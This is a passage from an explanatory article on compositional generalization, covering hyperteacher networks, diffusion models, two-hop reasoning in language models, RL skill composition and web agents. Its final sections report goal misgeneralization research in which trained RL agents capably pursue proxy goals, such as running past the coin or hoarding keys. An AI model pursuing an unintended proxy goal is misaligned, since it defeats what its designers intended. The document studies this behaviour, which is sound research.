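In the last three rows, the strengths are much easier to decode from the hidden layer than from the description, so the network had largely undone the scrambling. In networks that generalized poorly, a linear decoder could not recover the strengths well from the deeper layers, even when the networks received the strengths directly. Montero and colleagues' image networks also failed with perfectly separated inputs.

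Decodability seems more meaningful here than for the coloured shapes, because the decoder itself had to generalize. Redhardt and colleagues trained their decoders only on the training tasks and tested them on the withheld ones, whereas Uselis and colleagues trained theirs on all the pairs.

### Why larger networks did not just memorize

A larger network can store more separate answers, so one might expect it to memorize the training tasks and do worse on new ones. But memorizing every combination takes capacity that grows with the number of combinations, while a general rule can be much cheaper. Redhardt and colleagues prove that, for target networks of a fixed size, a ReLU network can approximate the whole hyperteacher to within an error ε with a number of neurons on the order of

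1/√ε + M

The proof builds such a network in three steps:

1. The network computes the combined matrix Σ zₖΘₖ. Each entry is a weighted sum of the strengths, which an ordinary layer can calculate.
2. It multiplies the entries by the inputs in x. ReLU units can't multiply directly, but ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, so the network only needs to compute squares. It approximates the curve of the square function with straight segments. With n equal segments between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1/(4n²), or 0.0025 for ten segments. The number of segments therefore grows as 1/√ε.
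3. It adds up the products, applies ReLU and multiplies by Ω.

Going from 16 to 32 modules increases the number of triples from 560 to 4,960, but only doubles the part of the neuron count that depends on the number of modules. As the family grows, the general solution becomes simpler relative to memorization. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn the general solution because training tends to favour simple solutions.

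The theorem shows that a small general solution exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. Training can miss such a solution, as it did with parity, and larger transformers tended to do worse on SCAN's "jump" test.

### Every module appears, but the training set is not connected

More tasks help only if the training set meets two conditions, which Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) identified in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*. Every module must appear in at least one training task, and the training set must be connected. The set is connected if every task can be reached from every other through a chain of training tasks in which each task shares a module with the next.

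Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine them in the pairs 1+2, 2+3, 4+5 and 5+6. Every module appears, but no training task combines any of modules 1, 2 and 3 with any of modules 4, 5 and 6. Schug and colleagues show that a learner can fit all four kinds of task perfectly and still fail on 1+6.

A simplified target network illustrates the problem. It has one input x and two hidden units, and its output is the sum of the hidden units' values. If modules 1 and 6 both have the weights (1, −1), each module alone gives ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, and the two together give 2|x|.

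Swapping the two hidden units in modules 4, 5 and 6 doesn't change the output for 4+5 or 5+6, because the order of the units makes no difference to their sum. But module 6 now has the weights (−1, 1), which cancel those of module 1, so the output for 1+6 becomes 0. Both versions agree on every training task, so no amount of data from those tasks can show which is correct. Adding the pair 3+4 to the training tasks connects the two groups and generally resolves the ambiguity, because the two versions give different outputs for that pair.

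Schug and colleagues prove that, given suitable data, a learner with the same modular design and size as the hyperteacher will generalize to every combination. The number of tasks the learner has to fit grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The size limit matters because a learner with a module for every training task could fit each one separately. In their experiments, modular networks generalized but ordinary ones did not.

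The later results show that ordinary networks can generalize too, but transformers needed fewer tasks, so design may still matter. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) extends the modular approach with a method for preparing modules before training on the task. On images composed of several small photographs, the method made each module sensitive to a single photograph.

Redhardt and colleagues tested the coverage conditions with M = 16 and K = 3. Networks generalized worse when one module never appeared in training, or when training divided the modules into two groups that never mixed. Making a few modules especially common did not hurt performance, but making a few so rare that each appeared in only about one training combination lowered it noticeably. A network can easily memorize such a module's few uses, as it can with "jump" in SCAN.

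### Combining rewards in a grid world

The same pattern appeared in a task about behaviour. Schug and colleagues had designed a family of grid worlds in which each module is a preference, expressed as a reward function, and each task combines several preferences. For example, one preference might reward reaching one kind of object, and another a different kind. The network has to learn the best policy, or choice of action in each situation, for the combined reward.

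Redhardt and colleagues withheld some combinations of preferences. With 16 preferences and up to three per task, accuracy on the withheld combinations was 92% for the identity, orthogonal and language descriptions, 84% for the interval shuffle and 82% for the invertible network. They could not test few-shot descriptions because these would have made the input too large.

More tasks and larger networks again improved generalization, while missing, disconnected or rare preferences reduced it. These networks receive a description of the preferences that apply, whereas the maze agents in a later section must learn their goal from training. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can act on a new combination of stated goals, not which goal it will adopt when several fit its training.

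### Do the image results conflict with this?

Redhardt and colleagues increased their data by adding new combinations, while Uselis and colleagues added images of the same combinations. The title of Redhardt and colleagues' paper therefore only seems to contradict Uselis and colleagues' finding that varied combinations matter more than the amount of data in image classification. Both groups found that more combinations help, and both saw better results as the number of concept values or modules grew.

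The coverage conditions also explain one of the image results. In the main test of data volume, each colour appeared with only one digit, so the training set was completely disconnected.

Unlike the hyperteacher networks, the image networks often failed to generalize even when the training set was connected. For example, accuracy on unseen pairs was poor with three colours, three digits and two training pairs per value, although that set is connected. One likely reason is that the hyperteacher networks receive a description that fully specifies the task, while an image network has to separate colour from shape in the pixels.

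How the parts combine also matters. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained transformers on chains of functions, such as sorting a string and then keeping only its vowels. When the functions were random one-to-one lookup tables, transformers trained only on final outputs scored 0% on unseen chains of every length from two to six, even though training included 80% of all chains of each length.

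Adding a function that returns its input unchanged raised accuracy to almost 100%, because many unseen chains now computed the same overall function as a chain in training. Redhardt and colleagues' definition of a task family excludes such duplicates, so duplicates can't explain the hyperteacher results. But hyperteacher tasks that share modules often have similar outputs, whereas changing one random lookup table in a chain changes nearly every output. Networks that generalize to new sums of modules may therefore still fail on new chains of steps.

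### Decodable parts in image generators

Redhardt and colleagues also looked for a link between decodability and compositional success in four text-to-image generators, FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They wrote 27 families of prompts, from animals in different colours to clothed animals with food for eyes. A vision-language model listed the parts it found in each image, and an image counted as successful only if every part matched the prompt.

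For each generator, the researchers trained linear decoders to identify the parts of the prompt from the model's internal activity, and tested them on held-out combinations. They avoided layers near the text input, where the prompt itself would be easy to read. In all four generators, families of prompts whose parts were more decodable tended to have higher success rates.

This correlation has an obvious alternative explanation. If a generator leaves out an animal's hat, activity near the end of the process may contain no trace of the hat because the image has none. Redhardt and colleagues also did not control the generators' training data, so some of the combinations may have appeared in it.

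### New images from old patches

Generators can also produce new combinations with a mechanism close to that of a local learner. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) begin with the fact that a model that removed noise perfectly on a finite training set could only reproduce its training images.

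At each step, the ideal model moves the noisy image u towards a weighted average of the training images xᵢ, with weights

wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖u − cxᵢ‖²/2σ²)

where σ is the current noise level and c shrinks the training images to match the noisy one. This is a Gaussian kernel on whole images. As the noise decreases, the kernel narrows until one training image has nearly all the weight, and the result is a copy of it.

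Convolutional networks cannot carry out this calculation exactly, because each pixel's update depends only on a surrounding patch. Kamb and Ganguli showed that the best possible model under this restriction uses the same formula but compares patches instead of whole images, so different parts of the new image can move towards different training images. Convolutional networks also apply the same weights everywhere, so a patch may come from any position in a training image.

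In their simplest example, the training set contains one all-black image and one all-white image, and the patches are 3 × 3 pixels. The model can then generate any black-and-white image in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the patch centred on it. This includes images with stripes two pixels wide, because at least six of the nine pixels in each patch have the same colour as the centre pixel. It excludes an image with a single black pixel on white, because the other pixels in that pixel's patch are white. The number of images the model can generate grows exponentially with image size.

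Kamb and Ganguli then compared the theory's images with those that trained convolutional networks produced from the same noise. They fitted only the patch size, which shrinks as the image forms. Across four datasets of small images, the median r² between the theory's images and the networks' was about 0.89 to 0.96, using the best version of the theory for each network. The theory also reproduced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the image develop separately, without any constraint on the total number of limbs.

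The patch theory is a weaker match for networks with attention, which connects distant parts of an image. For one such network, the patch theory's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the theory that the network copies training images. Networks with attention often produced a coherent object where the patch theory predicted a less coherent mixture.

Later work disputes how much of this comes from the network's design. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence from Lukoianov and colleagues that the statistics of the training images can themselves make a model rely on nearby pixels. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) finds both explanations incomplete. Trained on the same 1,000 photographs of faces, some local convolutional models copied them and others produced blurred images.

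In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) tested the role of locality more directly. The models trained on simple scenes of one to three objects, with information about the objects' positions, and then had to draw more objects at specified positions. A model that received a grid marking every object could draw up to seven. The limit was two when the grid marked only one randomly chosen object in each training scene, and three when the positions came as a list.

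Bradley then changed the second model so that each pixel could depend only on nearby pixels and nearby position marks. With the same training data, it could draw up to nine objects. A similar change to the model that used a list also raised its limit to nine.

Text prompts are harder to divide up in this way, because a word such as "watercolour" affects the whole image. In Stable Diffusion XL, Bradley found that each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels, but not on its own separate part of the prompt. The model's learned features showed more evidence of separation, because different parts of a prompt can affect different features even if they affect the same pixels.

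## Language models: combining known steps in new sequences

The transformers that failed on unseen chains of lookup tables had used every table in training. Language models often face the same kind of task, since predicting a program's output or filling in a web form can require familiar steps in a new order. Their success depends largely on which sequences of steps they trained on and whether they write down intermediate results.

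Most of the experiments below use fairly small models, because researchers can control how they are trained. Frontier models of late 2026 solve open research problems. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 result that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can become infinite in finite time. The failures of smaller models therefore show which conditions make it difficult to combine known steps, but they don't establish the limit of what language models can do.

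### Joining two facts without written steps

"Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a two-hop question. A model has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts. The model can write out these steps, which is called chain of thought, or it can answer immediately, which requires combining the facts internally.

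A model's immediate correct answer is weak evidence that it joined two facts if a training document already contained the answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on all these facts individually. For 450 pairs, they also included the two-hop question in training so that the models could learn how to join facts. They withheld the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?".

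A learner that copied the answer to the most similar training question would say "Hay", or give the birthplace of someone else's spouse. All four language models recalled the individual facts and did well on the withheld questions when they wrote out the steps, but scored at chance when they didn't. In the two models where Balesni and colleagues could measure the probability of an answer, the correct city was about as probable as a city picked at random from the other answers.

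One possible cause is the order of a transformer's layers. The model must look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace, because information passes through the layers only once. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, so order alone can't explain a score at chance. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training different layers on the two sets of facts, but this did not help. Training a middle layer to represent the bridge entity did not help either, because the effect did not carry over to new questions.

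The models did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. To test this, Llama 3 8B was trained on invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and could already recall from its earlier training who created Scala. It immediately gave the correct answer to about 20% of the two-hop questions. It could recall over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so a model that combined them perfectly would have scored roughly 65%.

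Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge entity causes the difficulty. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on Hay's birthplace teaches it to use "Hay" as an input. The model's internal codes for these two uses may not match. Hinton's family tree network had an explicit version of this problem, with separate input and output units for Colin. This doesn't explain why a single real fact should help. Perhaps a model trained on many mentions of Scala has codes for it that fit both uses, but the experiments did not test this.

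### Longer chains with written steps

Writing "Hay" solves the bridge entity problem because the word becomes part of the input for the next step. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) tested how far this method extends by training Qwen3-4B to apply five operations, such as reversing or rotating, to sequences of symbols. The table shows the model's accuracy on chains of different lengths.

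| Training chains | Written steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 1 step | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 3 and 5 steps | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

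Five operations allow at most 125 different three-step chains but almost two million nine-step ones, so nearly all the longest test chains were new. Each five-step training chain used at most two different operations, but training on them still helped the model with longer and more varied chains.

Liang and colleagues also ran a test much like SCAN's "jump" split. They kept one operation in the single-step training examples but removed it from all longer chains. On nine-step chains, the model with written steps scored 87.1% when the removed operation was "reverse" and 66.7% when it was "duplicate", the hardest case. Without written steps, the scores were 5.5% and 3.4%. Nine-step chains give the clearest result because, if the operations were drawn at random, about 87% of them would contain the removed operation, compared with 49% of three-step chains.

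Written steps help because the chance of a wrong answer is then no greater than the sum of the chances of an error at each step, starting from a correct state. If the final answer is wrong, some step must have been the first to go wrong, and the model took that step from a correct intermediate state. With a 1% chance of error at each of nine steps, at most 9% of answers would be wrong. Liang and colleagues prove a similar bound for the training loss, with an extra factor that depends on how many tokens each step contains but not on the number of steps.

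This bound is useful only if the model is reliable in the states that a long chain produces. A model trained on single steps has never seen a state with eight operations remaining, which probably explains much of its decline in accuracy on longer chains. If its errors were independent, 91.8% accuracy on three steps would imply 0.918³, or 77%, on nine, but it scored 22.3%.

Each written state also has to contain everything the next step needs. When Liang and colleagues removed the current sequence and the list of remaining operations from the written steps, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

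### New sequences that compute familiar functions

A model that does not write out its steps can still appear to handle new sequences. Pruthi and colleagues attribute most such successes to composition equivalence, where two different sequences of steps compute the same function. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as taking the letter first and then sorting, because a single letter is already sorted. A model that has learned the function from one order can reuse it for the other without combining the steps.

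Their earlier result with functions that return their input unchanged was one example. They also trained small transformers on six string functions, including sorting, extracting vowels and taking the most common letter, and varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. Models trained only on final answers had almost zero accuracy when no test sequence had an equivalent, and roughly 80% when all of them did. Fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B models showed the same trend. In effect, these models behaved like local learners that look up a whole function instead of a whole input.

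Scores also depend on how closely outputs must match for two sequences to count as equivalent. When Pruthi and colleagues required a match on at least 95% of inputs, models scored 84% on a test that supposedly contained no equivalents of training sequences. When they counted a match on as little as 1% of inputs, models scored 4% on such a test.

Their other factor, module coverage, is how well the training data represent the positions and neighbours that each step, or module, has in the test. Suppose training never puts "sort" first, or never puts it directly after "shift", but the test does. This is a graded version of the coverage conditions for the hyperteacher tasks. For positions, Pruthi and colleagues measure the mismatch as

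D = (1/k) Σ KL(test distribution at position j ‖ training distribution at position j)

where k is the number of positions. KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and grows large when steps that are common in the test are rare in training.

As D rose, accuracy fell both for models trained only on final answers and for models that wrote out every intermediate result. The models that wrote out their steps were almost perfect on new sequences of the trained length, but much less reliable on lengths far from it, where the positions of the steps also changed. Liang and colleagues' model did better on longer chains. It was a much larger, pre-trained model, and its written states listed the remaining operations, so the next one always came first.

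Equivalent sequences can also hide errors in written reasoning. On the string functions, models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results. This did not happen with the lookup tables, which had no equivalent sequences.

To test a more realistic task, Pruthi and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that includes predicting a program's output and has several programs for the same problem, often written quite differently. They chose nine functions with six programs each, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on four of the six programs for none, five or all nine of the functions. Accuracy on the remaining programs rose substantially when training included other programs for the same function, but only slightly when it did not. The effect remained when they replaced function names with random strings, so the model was not simply linking names to outputs.

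Performance on a few functions improved without any equivalent program in training. The researchers also could not control module coverage or program length in this benchmark, so equivalent programs may not explain the whole gain. Still, a model can score high on unseen programs without working through their steps.

### Web pages with more components

A web agent is a language model that operates a website, for example by clicking buttons and filling in forms. In *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built CompWoB+, a test in which each page combines three to eight web components drawn from ten basic kinds. It has 100 tasks for each number of components.

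Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% with three components to 19% with eight, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 97% to 46%. Some decline is unavoidable because each extra component is another chance to fail. If each component succeeds independently with the same probability p, three components all succeed with probability p³ and eight with p⁸. For Qwen3-8B, p³ = 0.85 gives p = 0.947 and an expected success rate of about 65% with eight components. The same calculation gives 92% for GPT-4o-mini. The actual rates are far lower, so combining components adds difficulty beyond that of the individual components.

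That difficulty may come partly from length, since a page with more components also has more irrelevant text. The test measures how well existing models handle increasingly crowded pages. Unlike the SCAN experiments, it did not withhold particular combinations from the models' training.

Li and colleagues' method makes the agent practise on parts of the page first. The agent picks a smaller goal, extracts the relevant part of the page and tries an action in an isolated copy. A script checks whether the action worked. Successful actions become examples in the prompt when the agent attempts the full page. At eight components, this raised success to 61% for Qwen3-8B and 88% for GPT-4o-mini, close to the rates expected if failures on each component were independent. The practice also gives the agent extra attempts and reliable feedback, so splitting up the page may not explain all of the improvement.

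Real websites have no clear boundaries between components. For WebArena, a benchmark of realistic sites, Li and colleagues had the agent judge its own practice attempts and trained it on those judgements. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 12.1% to 21.0%, compared with 12.5% after the same training without any splitting. Newer models start much higher, and Li and colleagues list GPT-5.5 at 67.3% on a closely related version of the benchmark.

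### Can reinforcement learning teach combination?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new skills or only makes them use existing skills more often. One argument for the second view is that the trained model's advantage over the original model shrinks when both get many attempts at each problem.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, published at ICLR 2026, that models can acquire new skills through reinforcement learning by combining old ones. In their task, a model predicts the result of transforming a string. A model that already knows the transformations f and g must learn to compute f(g(x)), which means applying g and then f to the result.

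*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* provides supporting evidence from a transformer whose entire pre-training data the researchers knew. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, the model solved withheld problems that the pre-trained version rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

Other experiments suggest that the model first needs some practice with combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts helped only if earlier training had included two-part problems. Knowing the separate skills was not enough, which the paper describes as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' conclusion. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar pattern for chains of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. Initial training on worked combinations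 brought it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. On an easier set of functions, accuracy was 48% after the initial training and 61% after reinforcement learning.

A likely reason is that this kind of training needs some correct attempts to reward. If a model solves a combined problem once in 1,000 tries and gets 16 tries at each problem, it will find a correct answer to fewer than 2% of the problems. Initial practice raises that share. Whether reinforcement learning seems to create a new skill may therefore depend on how often the starting model succeeds by chance.

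Training on separate steps does not replace training on combinations. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two using tasks on lists and other data structures. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might start with that step, then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

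Reinforcement learning on single steps improved performance on single steps but gave little or no gain on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Training on sequences improved both. He et al. attribute this partly to accumulating errors and partly to the intermediate states of a long sequence, which single-step training may not cover. Liang et al.'s model trained on single steps had the same disadvantage. *OMEGA* (2025) also found poor transfer in mathematics, where models often scored above 69% on separate skills but usually failed on problems that needed two of them together.

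The arrangement of the steps matters as well as their number. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Reinforcement learning helped models solve problems with more numbers than in training, and problems that required unseen arrangements of the calculation. The models remained weak on expressions such as 9 − (8 ÷ (1 + 3)), where most of the calculation is on the right.

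### Software that divides the task

Software around the model can also do part of the combining, as in least-to-most prompting. In Zhang and colleagues' systems, a learned way of dividing long inputs can transfer to a new subject. A system trained to find texts with a similar writing style got better at finding similar mathematics problems, which requires the same kind of search through a collection.

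Transfer was weaker when the new tasks needed a different kind of division. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on short tasks, which raised its average score on eight harder benchmarks only from 46.1 to 48.5. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 design artificial tasks that could be divided in the same way as each benchmark but had different content. Training on about 9,500 solutions to such tasks raised the average to 58.5. In some of the artificial tasks, prepared answers replaced calls to other models, so the training concentrated on how to divide the task. Since the designers knew the types of benchmark in advance, the gain does not show that the system can find a suitable division for any new task.

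Zhang and colleagues also tested directly whether the same model could combine tasks. They selected 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time individually and joined them into random chains of four, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. If failures were independent, the model would complete about 90% of the chains (0.975⁴). This estimate is slightly high, because selecting tasks by their scores favours lucky results. The model completed 55.2% of the chains when it worked through all four tasks in one growing history.

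Further training taught it to solve one task and pass the rest to a new copy of the system with an empty history, which raised the figure to 77.5%. Suggesting this approach in the prompt, without further training, lowered the figure to 47.2%. The extra training also lowered whole-chain success from 19.3% to 9.9% for the original Qwen3.8-27B, which solved only 57.7% of the individual tasks.

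## Maze agents: which goal is pursued when features are recombined

Most reinforcement learning agents receive only rewards, unlike the networks in Redhardt and colleagues' grid worlds, so they have to learn which goal to pursue as well as how to reach it. If two features always occur together in training, the agent gets the same rewards whichever one it pursues. When the features later appear separately, the agent may competently pursue the wrong one.

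Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the right end, generally ignoring the coin.

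In the unseen combination, the coin is somewhere other than the end of the level. A nearest-neighbour learner that copied the action from the most similar training image would probably run right too, because agents reached the coin in training by running right.

"Go to the right end" is only one description of what the agent learned. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

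Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. The maze agent needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese near the upper right corner, and it kept using the location as a guide until the region that could contain the cheese was quite large.

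### Failure of goal and failure of competence

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. Their slides give the example of a CoinRun agent that receives images with altered contrast. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not require the network to represent a goal explicitly.

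To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. The probability p_agt(τ) is an average over possible goals of how likely an agent with that goal would be to take the path. The probability p_dev(τ) is a similar average over policies that need not have any goal. Goal misgeneralization means that reward is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

This definition was tested in a small grid world. One policy went to where the goal had been in training, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for another policy, which had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started from a different square. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible for large environments.

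An agent can learn a substitute for the intended goal even if the two don't match perfectly in training. In another maze experiment, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

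### A preference for colour that depended on the colour channel

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Each object shares one feature with the training goal, so a learner that counts shared features would rate them equally. The agent went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 runs. Colour and shape both identified the goal perfectly during training, whereas in the earlier cases of shortcut bias, some training examples contradicted the shortcut.

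Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more specific cause for this behaviour than the apparent preference for colour over shape. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time, so they built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects and trained more than 1,000 agents.

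The images reach the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. On a black background, a red line doesn't appear in the green channel. An agent that relies on that channel detects only the gem, so it seems to choose by colour. If the line is green instead, the same agent detects both objects and can choose by shape.

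The results largely fit this explanation. With the original textured backgrounds, most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem. On black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. Agents' preference for the green line accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line, so something besides the channel also mattered.

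The agents in each experiment had the same training procedure and differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A result from one agent may therefore not hold for another trained with a different seed.

### Choices between 276 pairs of objects

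Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts its choices. Their agents navigated randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes, each with one goal object. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1.

Twelve agents each trained on one goal. Copies of these agents then trained further on a second goal, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Some analyses also included another 190 agents whose training mazes contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

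Each test maze contained two objects. With green and two new shapes included, there were 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. Each agent attempted 100 mazes for every pair, and Brown and Young recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

Without distractors, training never required a choice between objects, so the choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. The probability of choosing A over B then depends only on the difference between their scores:

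P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(score B − score A))

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This shows that the choices were mostly consistent, since a single score per object can't describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The result doesn't explain where the scores come from.

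Averaging the scores of all objects with a given feature revealed several patterns:

- Shape usually counted for more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.
- There were exceptions to this order. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.
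- Values from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds.
- A feature shared by both goals gained value and held back new ones. After training on a red diamond, training on a red cross mainly strengthened the preference for red. The agent valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

The preference for shape is the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found, although both groups used convolutional networks. Brown and Young link this preference to the networks' known bias towards shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that the choice of colours, the visibility of the objects and chance can also determine which feature the agent pursues. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, although their many similar histories partly make up for this.

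### Adding up the values of features

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young developed a model called latent policy gradients. It assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, so

V(red cross) = value of red + value of cross

When a maze contains objects a and b, the model's probability that the agent reaches a is

exp(V(a))/(exp(V(a)) + exp(V(b)) + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

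The model then simulates training with ten adjustable numbers, in place of the 4.8 million weights of the real network. A matrix S converts these numbers into feature values and controls how quickly each feature gains value. Each simulated step moves the numbers in the direction that most increases

p + τh(p)

where p is the probability of reaching the goal. The entropy h(p) is largest when the outcome is most uncertain, so the second term keeps p below 1. The size of each step is proportional to 1 − τV(goal). Training on a goal therefore changes its value until it reaches 1/τ, and then stops.

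If all values start at zero, the value of any other object x after training on a goal g is

V(x) = (1/τ) · sim(x, g)/sim(g, g)

In the simplest case, where training on one feature does not affect the others, sim(x, g) is the sum of the squared saliences of the features that x and g share. A feature's salience is its entry on the diagonal of S.

Suppose every shape has a salience of 2 and every colour a salience of 1. For an agent trained on a red cross, sim(g, g) is 2² + 1² = 5. A blue cross shares only the shape, so it gets 4/5 (0.8) of the red cross's value. A red ring shares only the colour, so it gets 1/5 (0.2). A blue ring shares neither feature, so it gets 0. With Brown and Young's fitted τ of 0.698, the agent would choose the blue cross over the red ring in about 70% of the runs in which it reached either.

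This formula has the form of a kernel machine with the goal as its only training example. The kernel adds up shared features, so a blue cross can get most of the red cross's value. A narrow Gaussian kernel on the same features would give both the blue cross and the red ring a value close to zero.

In the matrix Brown and Young fitted to their agents, training on one feature can also raise or lower the value of another. For example, training on crosses lowers the value of rings. With the fitted similarities and values starting at zero, a blue cross gets about 0.63 of the red cross's value and a red ring about 0.25. Red is more salient than the diamond shape in this fit, which matches the behaviour of the agent that mainly favoured red after training on a red diamond.

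### Why earlier goals persist

The same arithmetic explains what happens in a second stage. The table continues the simple example, with a salience of 2 for shapes and 1 for colours. A value of 1 is the full value of a trained goal.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Red diamond only | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
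| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

After training on the red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 0.20 because it is red. The second stage only adds the missing 0.80, which it splits between cross and red in the ratio 4 to 1. Red therefore ends up higher than after training on the red cross alone, and the cross ends up lower. The second stage does not reduce the value of the diamond.

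The effect is larger with the fitted similarities. Training on the red diamond first, rather than on the red cross alone, lowers the value of the cross shape from 0.67 to 0.25 and raises the value of red from 0.33 to 0.75.

Brown and Young compare their model to the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning, which predicts a similar effect called blocking. Once an animal has learned that a light signals food, it learns little about a tone later added to the light, because it already expects the food.

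The simple model also implies that order doesn't matter when the two goals share no features, since the second goal then starts with no value. Brown and Young likewise saw no strong effect of order in the agents when the goals shared no features, but reversing the stages could change the agents' preferences considerably when the goals shared one.

### How much of the behaviour is additive

Brown and Young compared their model with several alternatives, using KL divergence to measure how far the predicted choices were from the observed ones (lower is better). For the last column, they fitted each model only to agents with one training stage and tested it on agents with two.

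| Model | All agents | Two-stage agents, not used in fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
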